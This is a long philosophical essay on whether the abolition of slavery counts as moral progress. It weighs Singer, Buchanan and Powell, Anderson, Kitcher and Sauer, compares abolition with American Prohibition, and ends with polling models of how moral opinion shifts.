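The best-known argument for equal standing starts from the need to justify oneself to other people. Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, observes that someone living in a group cannot defend his conduct by saying "it benefits me", since that gives the others no reason to accept it. He needs a disinterested reason, one that does not favour his own interests merely because they are his. Singer extends this requirement into the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. He applies the principle much as Hare did, by imagining himself in each person's place and adding up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

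Other principles are disinterested too. "Everyone should look after himself" favours nobody in particular, and neither does "never tell a lie". Singer asks why a group should adopt such a rule, and considers three answers:

- The rule serves everyone's interests. Equal consideration is then the more basic principle, and the rule is only a means to it.
- The speaker prefers the rule. His preference should count, but no more than an equally strong preference for a kind of food.
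- The rule is true whatever anyone wants. The speaker then has to explain what such truths are, how we know them and why they give us reasons to act. Singer thought nobody had managed this.

So far the argument covers only one group, and a planter can be fair to other planters while owning slaves. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people board to go a few metres and then find hard to leave. The planter already agrees that "it benefits me" does not justify what he does to his neighbour. If he defends slavery by saying "it benefits my people", he is giving the same kind of reason on behalf of a larger group. Consistency should therefore lead him to count the interests of the people he owns. Abolition is an improvement because it brings the law closer to what consistent reasoning requires.

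Singer's history of inheritance law shows that the process was uneven. In many parts of Europe, the authorities once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly ended the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon then limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries treated the French the same way, and France lifted that restriction in 1819. England gave foreigners equal rights of inheritance only in 1870.

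Reasoning may widen people's moral concern less than Singer thinks. According to Albersmeier, Huemer objects that a person can care about his whole tribe and nobody outside it without making a logical error. The claim that tribal membership does not matter is itself a substantive moral claim. A planter could also adopt the general rule that every people should favour its own, which treats all peoples alike. Singer can still ask why anyone should accept that rule, but he would then be asking the planter to justify it to the people it harms, and the planter can refuse without contradicting himself.

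In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer admitted that he had been ambivalent about objective truth in ethics. He now accepts that moral judgments can be beliefs in objective truths. A realist can simply hold that the planter's rule is false, but a preferentist who hoped to derive equal standing from preferences can no longer cite Singer in support.

A planter who gives everyone's preferences equal weight can still accept slavery in some circumstances, as Hare conceded about his imaginary island of Juba. Having your preferences counted equally in a sum protects you less than having a status that forbids anyone to own you.

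### From enslaved people to animals

Singer thinks that limiting equal consideration to our own species is as arbitrary as limiting it to our own race. He would extend it to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. The principle gives equal weight to similar interests, so it doesn't require treating a mouse like a person. A mouse has no interest in education, but it has an interest in avoiding pain, and its pain matters as much as the same amount of ours.

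Jeremy Bentham connected the two cases in a book published in 1789, in a passage that Albersmeier quotes. He credits the French with discovering that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to "the caprice of a tormentor". He adds that people may one day recognise that the number of a creature's legs is an equally poor reason. For Bentham, the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?"

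Enslaved people could say what they wanted, as Mary Prince did to British readers, but animals can't. This matters politically because people have to infer a calf's wishes from its behaviour, and those who eat veal have an interest in underestimating them. But a preferentist doesn't need a new principle to include the calf. If satisfying a preference is good whoever has it, the calf's preference for staying with its mother counts according to its strength.

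Singer extends moral standing only to sentient beings, for a reason that a preferentist can share. The ecologist Aldo Leopold wanted ethics to cover land as well. He recalled that Odysseus, on returning from Troy, hanged a dozen slave-girls as a disposal of property, and he thought people still treated land the same way. Singer replies that when he tries to imagine being a tree or a mountain, he finds nothing to imagine. A tree has no preferences, so including it in a sum of preferences does not change the total.

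### A list of improvements

Buchanan and Powell list changes that most people already regard as progress and sort them into ten types, rather than deriving moral progress from a principle. The first item on the list is the retreat of slavery, beginning with British abolition. They focus on "inclusivist" moralities, which extend standing to all human beings and some animals, whatever group they belong to and whether or not they can help or harm anyone. The last condition excludes the view that morality is a bargain for mutual advantage, under which a planter could keep his bargain with his neighbours and owe nothing to people who could not hurt him.

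By this standard, abolition was progress because more people came to recognise the equal moral status of Africans. The recognition was far from complete, even among abolitionists. Buchanan and Powell deny that all progress consists of inclusion. Another type, which they call "proper de-moralization", occurs when people rightly stop condemning something harmless. A society that no longer thinks it wicked to lend money at interest may have improved without recognising anyone new as an equal.

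Buchanan and Powell treat the whole list as provisional. Earlier generations made serious moral errors, and we are still prone to the biases that helped cause them, so any present standard may need revision. They think even the requirements for progress could become stricter. If peaceful reform became common, people might call a change progress only if it came about without serious harm or wrongdoing. They contrast American abolition, which took a civil war that killed about 700,000 combatants, with British abolition, which they say involved no bloodshed. They overlook the 1831 uprising in Jamaica and its brutal suppression.

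A critic may object that this modesty leaves the theory empty, because nothing unites the ten types. Buchanan and Powell answer that we have no good reason to expect morality itself to be unified. That seems fair, but Albersmeier points out that even a provisional account needs a working definition. Without one, Buchanan and Powell can hardly explain why abolition belongs on the list and its reversal does not, except by appealing to judgments their readers already share.

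### A deeper grasp of justice

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, ties moral progress to concepts people already have. Their moral beliefs improve when they understand a concept such as justice more deeply, and their practices improve when they apply that understanding in their behaviour or institutions. Britons in 1750 already had a concept of justice. By 1838, on this view, they better understood what it required and whom it covered, and had changed the law accordingly. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) explains that for Moody-Adams such progress is always local. We can say that Britain became freer or more just by some conception of freedom or justice, but not that the world became better without qualification.

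Buchanan and Powell object that she gives no criterion for distinguishing a deeper understanding of an old concept from the adoption of a new one. Suppose a planter used "justice" to mean giving free men their due, and an abolitionist used it to mean giving everyone their due. The abolitionist may have understood justice better if they shared one concept, but if they had two, Britain began to care about something else rather than coming to understand justice more deeply.

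It is also unclear what deepening involves. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* suggests that people work out together what justice means in different areas of life, and questions whether they do so before their practices change. *The dynamics of moral progress* uses abolition to argue that changes in beliefs and practices are intertwined.

Imagine two people who turn against slavery after reading Mary Prince. The first always believed that everyone deserves justice but knew nothing about life on a sugar estate. This reader applies an old concept to new facts, as the planter Edmund would if he learned the truth about the people he owned. The second believed that Britons owe justice only to one another, and has changed his mind about whom justice protects. A preferentist can easily say that the first reader learned something, but to say the same of the second, she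 needs a reason to think the wider concept of justice is better.

Both sides of the dispute over emancipation could claim the deeper understanding of justice. The slave-owner who asked whether it was just that he should be "the only sufferer" from emancipation might have described greater respect for property as a deeper understanding of justice. He had forgotten the people he owned, who had suffered far more. But we can object to his idea of justice on those grounds only if we think justice covers them.

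### Did the winners choose the principle?

All three accounts face the familiar charge of circularity, that the people who won the argument over slavery, or their heirs, chose a principle and then used it to conclude that they had progressed. Albersmeier observes that any moral theory implies that things improve as more people accept the theory and act on it. The masters of Breck can therefore use their own theory to define progress as easily as we can use ours.

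In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2017) discuss Dale Jamieson's attempt at an index of progress. The index includes the abolition of war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, and respect for animals and nature. Jamieson concedes that it will be hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism. Some religious believers, for instance, would measure progress by the spread of their own faith.

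If Singer is right about what equal standing requires, most present societies fall well short of it because of how they treat animals. In 1981 he also thought that concern for all human beings was still a long way from acceptance in practice. People therefore don't seem to have chosen the principle to flatter themselves. This answers the accusation of complacency, but it doesn't give a planter any reason to accept the principle.

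A better answer would start from something he already accepted. Musschenga and Meynen hold that most judgments of progress rest on an "evaluative base", a set of values or principles that the speaker needs to share with the intended audience. Most Dutch people today would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but Musschenga and Meynen doubt that the Dutch of that century would. If abolitionists argued from principles that their opponents already professed, the winners did not invent the standard.

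Mary Prince made such an argument in her book. By comparing enslaved people with English servants, she asked the English to apply in Antigua a standard they already applied at home. A defender of slavery who thought his own cook should be paid and free to leave had to explain why Prince should not be.

Arguments of this kind were widely available, given Brown's evidence that nearly every tradition already had doubts about slavery. Singer also quotes *An American Dilemma* (1944), the economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of US race relations. Myrdal noticed that people who criticise one another's morals regularly appeal to values that concern all human beings, because every group professes them and they have the most prestige. Public argument makes people more aware of conflicts between these values and their local customs, and puts the customs under pressure. Well before the civil rights movement's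 successes in the 1960s, Myrdal thought American society was moving rapidly towards these more general values.

### Who counts as everyone

People can profess a general principle without agreeing on its scope. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC for a soldier named Pythion. According to the inscription, he killed seven men and "brought sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth". Whoever wrote it evidently did not count the dead enemies or their families. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks, but not foreigners. A biblical law that Singer quotes forbids Israelites to treat one another as slaves, but lets them buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their sons.

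Defenders of Atlantic slavery could limit their principles in the same way. Singer notes that, less than two hundred years before he wrote, some Europeans still regarded Africans as outside ethics altogether. A planter could agree that servants should be free to leave bad masters but claim that Africans were not fit for that freedom. If he meant that Prince could not manage her own affairs, her trading and saving in Antigua showed that he was factually wrong, and his own principle covered her. But if he excluded her simply for being African, an opponent would have to argue, as Bentham did, that skin colour is no reason for such treatment. The appeal to shared principles therefore works best against planters who justified the exclusion with a factual claim.

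Buchanan and Powell add that a society's structure affects how well its members can judge. They describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France wrote to her daughter. After affectionate family news, she mentions a protest against taxes in a nearby village. The authorities had broken its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she calls this a fine example. Tocqueville thought such callousness was possible only where people were extremely unequal. Inequality can also seem to confirm the beliefs behind it, because people who are denied an education have little chance to show what they could do with one.

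Buchanan and Powell conclude that human rights are easiest to assess where people already enjoy them to some extent. Their reason is that equality makes people's abilities easier to see, and a sceptic about equality should want that evidence too. Their argument does not depend on equals tending to approve of equality, which would let the winners judge their own case.

### When a wider circle is not better

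If equal standing is the right principle, we could measure a society's progress by how many kinds of beings it gives moral standing. Musschenga and Meynen class this as a formal criterion and note that it is easy to apply. They report two similar criteria from the philosopher Godlovitch, who thinks morality also progresses when it forbids more kinds of conduct and when its existing demands become stricter. By Godlovitch's criteria, a society that began to condemn all lending at interest would have improved, but Buchanan and Powell would call that a step backwards.

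Counting more beings can also be a mistake. Imagine a village whose people believe that their river is a person and throw a tenth of the harvest into it while some of their children go hungry. Their moral circle is wider than their neighbours', and they would do better to narrow it. Buchanan and Powell call moralities like this "promiscuous", and those that leave out beings with a real claim to inclusion "truncated". They suspect that leaving out too many beings usually does more harm than including too many. Albersmeier points out that anyone who treats wider inclusion as progress assumes that the existing morality is too exclusive. This is a moral assumption, though surely a correct one in the case of slavery.

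Wider concern may also weaken a person's commitments to those close to her. Buchanan and Powell think this could go too far, even if everyone she now includes deserves moral concern. They note that liberal cosmopolitans and liberal nationalists both believe in the equal worth of all people but disagree about what equal worth requires.

Some moral circles have narrowed when they should not have. The Code Napoléon took back part of what the National Assembly had given foreigners, and France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802, eight years after abolishing it. Equal standing lets us call the restoration of slavery a decline, which we could not do if progress were just the passage of time. But such reversals count against a confident reading of Singer's escalator. He allows that other forces can crush reasoning, and describes the expansion of ethics as "long and erratic". If setbacks are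 frequent enough, it becomes hard to tell a slow expansion from a random walk.

### Equal standing as a preference

A preferentist could adopt equal standing as a higher-order preference about how to treat other preferences. Clara, for example, wants everyone's interests to count equally, whatever she or anyone else wants on a particular issue. Her preference is settled, because she wants the rule to hold even if she later stops caring about it. This preference lets her call abolition progress and the French restoration of slavery a decline, and criticise her society's treatment of animals before most people agree with her.

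Singer originally held that a preference for a moral principle should count no more than any other preference of equal strength. He meant this to stop defenders of conventional rules from giving their own preferences special authority, but it applies equally to Clara's preference for equal consideration. If that is only a preference, it is one of the preferences to be added up, and cannot also determine how to add them. The later Singer can reply that equal consideration is a moral truth, but Clara can't if preferences are her only standard.

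Conrad, a master in Breck, has an equally settled preference that only free people's interests should count. He wants that to remain so even if he grows soft in old age, and by his standard the return of slavery was progress. A neutral judge could not decide between him and Clara by asking what people prefer about higher-order preferences, because the two can disagree at that level and at every further one. We can imagine a mirror society that reverses the preferences at every level, so the symmetry argument applies each time.

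A neutral judge may still be able to recognise a difference between Clara and Conrad. Clara would want everyone to count equally whether she were free or enslaved, while Conrad might give up his rule if he were one of the people it excluded. How a preference changes with a person's position is part of its pattern, not its content. The judge could therefore count only the higher-order preferences that people would keep in every position.

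In the 90/10 society, suppose that the 90 free supporters of slavery want to exclude the 50 enslaved people from the count, but 80 of these supporters would change their minds if they were enslaved. That leaves 10 votes for exclusion. The 10 free opponents would favour equal counting in any position. Even if 45 of the enslaved people would favour exclusion as masters, the other 5 would still favour equal counting, which then wins 15 to 10.

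The result could change with different people. If 20 of the supporters were fanatics who would accept exclusion even for themselves, exclusion would win by 20 to 15. Conrad can also reject the test. Anyone who counts only preferences that survive a change of position assumes that rules should be acceptable from every position, and Conrad sees no reason to agree. Clara's preference gives her a direction, but she and Conrad now disagree about which higher-order preferences should have authority.

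An expressivist can accept this more easily, because she never promised to be neutral. She can adopt equal standing as a moral commitment and use it to judge Conrad, without claiming that an impartial count of preferences would support her. To persuade him, though, she has to start from something he already accepts. If he excludes people because he thinks they could not manage if freed, she can ask what happened when others like them became free.

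## Emancipation as a test of moral beliefs

Defenders of slavery made many predictions about what would happen if it ended, and after 1834 people could check them. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) uses such episodes to answer the charge that the winners of a moral dispute always judge it by their own standard. She proposes starting with how a change came about rather than with its result. If a society changed its norms because it learned something, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

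Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, compare this approach to medical research. Patients' recoveries are weak evidence for a drug, since they might have recovered anyway. A double-blind trial is stronger evidence because it keeps the researchers' hopes from affecting the result. Anderson looks for similar safeguards in ethics and finds two in the history of abolition. These are the correction of bias and the "experiment in living", in which people try new rules and find out whether they can live with them.

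### How power biases moral judgment

Anderson understands right and wrong in terms of principles that everyone could accept. In the podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she argues that powerful people are badly placed to learn what others can accept. They make the rules, and the people who suffer under those rules usually have to comply, so the powerful easily mistake submission for agreement. For example, people enslaved by an owner like John Wood, who whipped Mary Prince after she tried to find someone to buy her, would rarely tell him what they really thought of slavery.

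Anderson's example of a well-meaning but biased thinker is Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately. He also opposed slavery as a violation of people's rights, but he wanted most of the enslaved to wait decades for freedom because he feared that sudden emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Condorcet could reply that votes for women would not bankrupt anybody, but he was still giving the owners' fortunes far more weight than decades of forced labour. Pointing out his inconsistency would not have shown him which way to resolve it, since he could have made women wait too.

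Anderson argues elsewhere that moral argument largely failed to change slaveholders' minds. Slaveholders and their opponents both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God, but they disagreed about what these implied for slavery. Her remedy is "contention", which includes petitions and boycotts as well as escapes, broken tools and stolen pigs. Enslaved people showed through such acts that they rejected the rules. Anderson also points out that slaves kept escaping to the northern states, while free workers did not go south in comparable numbers asking to be enslaved.

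A preferentist can accept nearly all of this. She needs to know what people want and how strongly, and someone who risks a whipping to escape provides good evidence of both. But slaveholders also took great risks for what they wanted, and the Confederacy fought a four-year war to protect slavery. If the test is what everyone can accept, abolition fails too, because the planters rejected it as firmly as the enslaved rejected slavery. Protest therefore shows that some people reject an arrangement, but not whether everyone would accept its replacement, and somebody has to try the replacement to find out.

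### The "mighty experiment"

The British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he proposed it to Parliament in May 1833, according to the historian Gabriel. Defenders of slavery in Britain and the United States had made several predictions about such a reform:

- Enslaved people would gain nothing from freedom, because they were already content. British slaveholders described them as a contented peasantry, as *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) notes. American slaveholders claimed that they were happier than northern "wage slaves", whom employers dismissed in bad times.
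- Freed people would not work steadily without compulsion, so the plantations would fail.
- Freed people could not look after themselves and would sink into misery.
- Even opponents of slavery would eventually be glad to see it return.

The prediction about contentment failed badly. History in Focus, a website for historians, reports that few planters had expected to lose so much of their permanent labour force. Planters had to look for replacements as far away as India and China. If the workers had been content, planters would hardly have had such trouble keeping them.

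The prediction about plantations was partly right. In 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed falling output on the difficulty of getting steady labour and on the high wages planters had to pay. But freed people could refuse plantation work and still work for themselves. Many in Jamaica became smallholders and grew food to eat and to sell, so they could evidently look after themselves. They never campaigned for the return of slavery, though many planters would have welcomed it.

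Abolitionists made mistaken predictions too. The historian Guelzo, discussing Drescher's work, describes emancipation as an attempt to prove Adam Smith's claim that self-interest makes free labour superior to slave labour. Abolitionists persisted even though earlier experiments in Haiti and Sierra Leone had been discouraging. They also hoped that freed people would become "peasants", by which they usually meant plantation workers rather than independent farmers. Freed people preferred their own land, which disappointed abolitionists as well as planters.

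Judged by sugar output, the experiment often failed, and where it succeeded, coercion was sometimes part of the reason. The American Historical Association reports that sugar output in British Guiana rose in the 1840s and 1850s with the help of indentured workers, who could be fined or imprisoned for leaving a plantation or "malingering". An observer in 1871 compared such a colony to a factory with a wall around it to keep the workers in. If sugar output were the measure of success, this coercion would count in favour of emancipation.

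Anderson answers that everyone affected by an experiment should help to interpret it as well as design it. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have allowed them. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about what they could do. On her account, people discovered some of what freedom required only after emancipation.

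A critic can fairly object that this evidence is too thin to support a general theory of moral progress. Three emancipations are a small sample, and the later ones were not independent of the earlier ones. A war ended American slavery, so it is hard to isolate what protest contributed. The political scientist Neta Crawford has argued that moral arguments helped to end slavery, perhaps more in some countries than in others. Protest by the victims also cannot be necessary for all progress, since children and animals did not organise for the laws that protect them, and future generations cannot organise.

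The objection is strong against any claim that protest is the main way to improve a society's morals. It is much weaker against Anderson's narrower claim that slaveholders held false beliefs about the people they owned, and that emancipation showed some of those beliefs to be false. One well-documented case is enough to show that a planter was wrong to say Jamaicans could not live without masters.

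### Morality as the answer to a problem

Abolition might also count as progress because it solved a problem. Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist philosopher, holds that our ancestors invented ethical codes about 50,000 years ago to remedy "altruism failures", which are roughly cases in which one person fails to respond to what another wants or needs. On this view, as Sodoma explains in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, a change in an ethical code is progress if it helps the code remedy such failures. Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress, rather than the reverse.

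Slavery is easy to criticise by this standard. Wood knew that Mary Prince wanted to buy her freedom, and he refused to sell it to her. Emancipation took away his power to ignore such wishes. Kitcher's later work also calls for experiments. According to Blunden and Lane, he thinks a society may give one group fewer opportunities than another only if the group has shown itself less able to use them, which can be tested only by letting its members try.

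Functional accounts do not need a picture of the perfect society, and Sodoma thinks this makes them more compatible with pluralism. The philosopher David Wong, for instance, holds that the functions of morality are to organise beneficial cooperation and to help each person reconcile conflicting inclinations. Different communities could improve at both without adopting the same morality. Arden, the imagined country that closed its prisons, might have become better at dealing with crime, and so might a neighbour that made its prisons more humane.

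Sodoma prefers this to the assumption that all progress leads to a single moral outlook. European thinkers since the Enlightenment often took their own societies as the model for everyone else's, and their idea of progress became entangled with colonialism. Her warning is reasonable, but without limits, pluralism would excuse Breck, the imagined country that brought back slavery. A slave society can be well organised, and its masters may cooperate with one another. Sodoma acknowledges the worry that functional accounts might justify immoral norms, but she assumes that some version can avoid this. That is a large assumption, since many societies kept slaves for centuries without collapsing.

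Kitcher's own account condemns slavery more clearly, but possibly because he has built a moral standard into the function he assigns to ethics. Allen Buchanan points out that Kitcher's history must begin with something non-moral to explain where morality came from. Kitcher begins with people learning to follow rules to solve a practical problem. If the problem was quarrelling within a small band, a code that kept the peace among slaveholders could solve it. If the problem was any failure to respond to anybody's wishes, slavery made it worse, but Kitcher then has to explain why outsiders' wishes were part of the problem. Buchanan accuses Kitcher of equivocating about the original function. A reviewer of *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher's 2011 book, also asks whether it is good to fulfil the function of ethics, a question Kitcher himself acknowledges.

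The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has a related theory that progress is a learning process that makes a society better at solving its problems. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies that better problem-solving is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials used what they had learned to plan the murder of millions of people more effectively. And when a country allows gay couples to marry, it may be extending an existing institution to people it had excluded for no good reason, without getting better at solving problems. A functionalist could answer that the exclusion was itself a problem. But the people who enforced it did not think so, and we need some standard to say they were wrong.

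### Institutions that keep what works

Sauer is more willing to state his moral standards. He still thinks history has a direction, though no final goal. *Moral Teleology* (2023) borrows a motto from Ralph Waldo Emerson, "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". One of Emerson's examples is that juries stop convicting when the criminal law becomes too savage. Sauer does not think such pressures require moral facts independent of human minds.

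Sauer describes several causes of improvement. As societies grow, they may let more people share in the benefits of cooperation, and on fairer terms. Scientists discredit false beliefs about groups, social movements demand rights, and people who live by new rules show others that it can be done. Institutions then preserve the gains, so that each generation does not have to rediscover them. He thinks moral progress happens mainly in these institutions and not in individual minds.

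A filter of this kind could produce a direction even if reforms were random. Suppose a society tries one reform per generation, each as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and its institutions retain 60 per cent of the beneficial reforms and 40 per cent of the harmful ones. The average net gain is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1 reforms per generation. After 20 generations the average net gain is 2 reforms, but the typical variation due to chance is about 3. The average gain matches that variation only after 49 generations, which is more than a thousand years. Even if Sauer is right, a few centuries of history might not show it clearly.

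The filter could also work in the opposite direction. Colonial laws against leaving a plantation preserved part of the old system just as effectively as the Act of 1833 preserved emancipation. Sauer answers that improvement comes when the right mechanisms operate within the right institutions. This is plausible, but hard to test unless we can identify the right institutions before we know their results. Emerson's motto about mismanagement is also hard to reconcile with slavery, which lasted for thousands of years.

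### Prohibition as a control

If every reform that a determined movement achieved passed these tests, we would learn little from applying them to abolition. This reference adds its own comparison with American Prohibition, a useful control because the country reversed it. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making, transport and sale of alcohol from January 1920, and the Twenty-first repealed the ban in December 1933. Many supporters saw Prohibition as moral progress, and some earlier temperance campaigners had also opposed slavery.

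Prohibition does surprisingly well when judged by protest and bias. Many of its early campaigners were women who could not vote and whose husbands could legally drink away the family's money. In the winter of 1873–74, women marched into saloons and prayed until some owners agreed to close. Few of these women stood to profit from a ban, while brewers and distillers had a financial interest in opposing one. But hostility to Catholics and immigrants also won votes for Prohibition. Repeal also had self-interested supporters, including rich men who hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace taxes on their incomes.

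Prohibition had mixed results. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its previous level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent. The preacher Billy Sunday had predicted that jails would stand empty, but the federal prisons filled up. Bootleggers bribed the police, and juries in some cities often refused to convict, much as Emerson would have expected.

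| Test | British emancipation | Prohibition | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from people with little power | Yes, from the enslaved | Yes, from women without the vote | Partly, from city voters with too few seats in Congress |
| Self-interest among supporters | Limited | Limited | Considerable |
| Supporters' main predictions | Wrong about plantation output | Right about drinking, wrong about crime | Right that legal sales would bring in taxes |
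| Later opinion among those meant to benefit | Freed people did not ask for slavery back | Many women campaigned for repeal | No national movement succeeded in restoring the ban |

Protest and disinterested support preceded both emancipation and Prohibition, so they cannot by themselves identify an improvement. The two reforms differ in what people thought of them after living under them. Pauline Sabin, a Republican organiser, had supported Prohibition in the abstract but founded a women's movement for repeal in 1929 after seeing how it worked. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller who had given money to support Prohibition, publicly backed repeal in 1932. Freed people in Jamaica had many complaints about their new lives, but they did not conclude that emancipation had been a mistake.

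A neutral judge can use this difference, since it concerns people's preferences before and after a change. She could count a reform as better if its intended beneficiaries still want it after trying it, and as worse if they want it undone. Emancipation does better than Prohibition on this test, whatever the reforms were for. But the test is not all she needs, because it relies on her choice to ask the intended beneficiaries. Planters continued to regret emancipation, just as many drinkers had always opposed Prohibition. A campaigner who thought drinking was a sin could also call Prohibition a success because people drank less, and a planter could call emancipation a failure because Jamaica produced less sugar.

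### How much a preferentist can accept

We can describe much bias without deciding who is right. A planter's opinion of slavery depends on his position, and he can punish anyone who contradicts him. An enslaved woman's opinion may depend on her position too, but she can hardly avoid learning what her owner wants, while he can easily remain ignorant of her wishes. A preferentist therefore has a factual reason to distrust his account of her wishes, but need not discount his own wish for profit, which he presumably reports correctly.

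Besides accurate reports, Anderson and Kitcher want moral inquiry to give everyone's perspective equal weight. Blunden and Lane argue that this presupposes "moral universalism", the view that all human beings have equal moral standing simply because they are human. They quote Anderson's remark that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity". A planter who denied that enslaved people had equal standing would not accept equal weighting as a neutral rule. Blunden and Lane also cite research showing that support for universalism still varies widely around the world. If we want to count the spread of universalism as progress, we cannot justify that judgment with a method that assumes universalism.

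Hare's argument had the same gap. A preferentist who simply accepts as a moral principle that everyone's preferences count equally can treat protest as evidence of what people want and judge experiments by how well they satisfy everyone concerned. Without that principle, free people could run careful experiments, correct one another's biases and listen to every free citizen's complaints while ignoring the people they owned.

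Blunden and Lane offer a functionalist reply, arguing that universalist norms help people cooperate in large societies where most of them are strangers. These norms work best when people accept them for their own sake. A merchant who is honest only when it pays will cheat when it stops paying, and strangers who know this will not trust him. The argument is meant to give people who already live by universalist norms more confidence in them by showing what needs they serve, not to prove that universalism is true.

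A preferentist should find this attractive, since almost everyone, including planters, wants the benefits of cooperation. It is less convincing as a case against slavery. Sugar planters traded across an ocean with merchants they rarely met, and they could keep their word to them while whipping the people who cut the cane. The need for trust gave a planter a reason to deal fairly with anyone who could refuse to deal with him. Enslaved people could not refuse, so planters did not have to bargain with them until emancipation let them leave.

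## Measured shifts in moral opinion

Historians have to infer what freed people thought of emancipation from how they behaved. For recent moral changes, pollsters have asked the public the same questions for decades. If moral opinion has a direction, their polls should show it.

Opinion on same-sex relations is the best-known example. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages, and by 2022, 71 per cent did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Over that period, the odds of support (the share in favour divided by the share not in favour) roughly doubled every ten years. Support has since fallen to 65 per cent. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 62 per cent. Most of the recent decline is among Republicans,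 whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 to 37 per cent in four years, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent.

One rise and one partial fall prove little, since a random walk can also drift in one direction for a long time. A better test would cover many issues and use a theory that predicts which way opinion on each will move.

### Why some arguments spread

Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and several colleagues have developed such a theory. It starts from moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, while those about loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its ideals. In surveys, liberals say they care mainly about the first three, and conservatives say they give all six similar weight.

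An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. Support for same-sex marriage has a large advantage, because its supporters appeal to fairness and liberty and its opponents mostly to purity and authority. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an advantage could shift a whole population's opinion.

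Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. In each round, everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. Conservatives and liberal opponents of same-sex marriage change their minds 20 per cent of the time when they hear an argument against their view. Liberal supporters do so only 10 per cent of the time, because most arguments against same-sex marriage don't appeal to them.

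- In the first round, 250 liberal opponents hear a supporter and 50 of them switch. Another 250 liberal supporters hear an opponent and 25 of them switch. Support among liberals rises from 500 to 525.
- Among conservatives, 50 people switch in each direction, so nothing changes.
- In the second round, 1,025 of the 2,000 people are supporters, so conservatives hear from supporters slightly more often. About 51 conservatives switch to support and 49 switch to opposition.

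Liberals shift toward one side because its arguments suit them better, and conservatives follow because they hear that side more often. Opinion changes faster when that side's argument advantage is larger or when there are more liberals.

The model does not depend on whether same-sex marriage is good. In a society where everybody responded to loyalty and authority but only some people responded to harm and fairness, the same equations would predict a shift in the opposite direction. The model therefore allows its own version of the mirror society. It predicts a liberal shift because Strimling and his colleagues found that people in every country with suitable data rely more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity.

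### Better than a random walk

The group's first large test, in 2019, compared the theory's predictions for 74 issues with more than 40 years of polling. It found that opinion moves fastest where the arguments are one-sided, as on gay rights. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that both sides have powerful arguments on euthanasia and banning pornography, and that opinion on these issues changes more slowly. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that support from individual-focused arguments explained more than half of the variation between issues in how fast opinion changed.

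Explaining past trends is easier than predicting new ones, so Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, compared three ways of forecasting opinion. One assumed no change, which is the best forecast for a random walk, another extended past trends, and the third used argument advantage. They first tested the methods on old data, using surveys up to 2010 to forecast 63 opinions in 2018. The typical error was 6.7 percentage points for no change, 5.3 for past trends and 4.5 for argument advantage.

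They then published forecasts for a survey whose results nobody had yet seen. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021 and moved it from interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. Argument advantage predicted the right direction of change for 68 per cent of 60 opinions, compared with an average of 50 per cent for guessing. But it explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the size of the changes, and its typical error was 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. Extending past trends produced the same average error.

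The forecasts do better without 14 opinions connected with the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. They then get the direction right for 76 per cent of the remaining opinions and explain 39 per cent of the variation. But Strimling and colleagues had not planned this exclusion in advance, and almost any forecast improves if we leave out the events that upset it. The 60 opinions also cover only 21 themes, so they are not 60 independent tests. The forecasts still beat a random walk, but only modestly.

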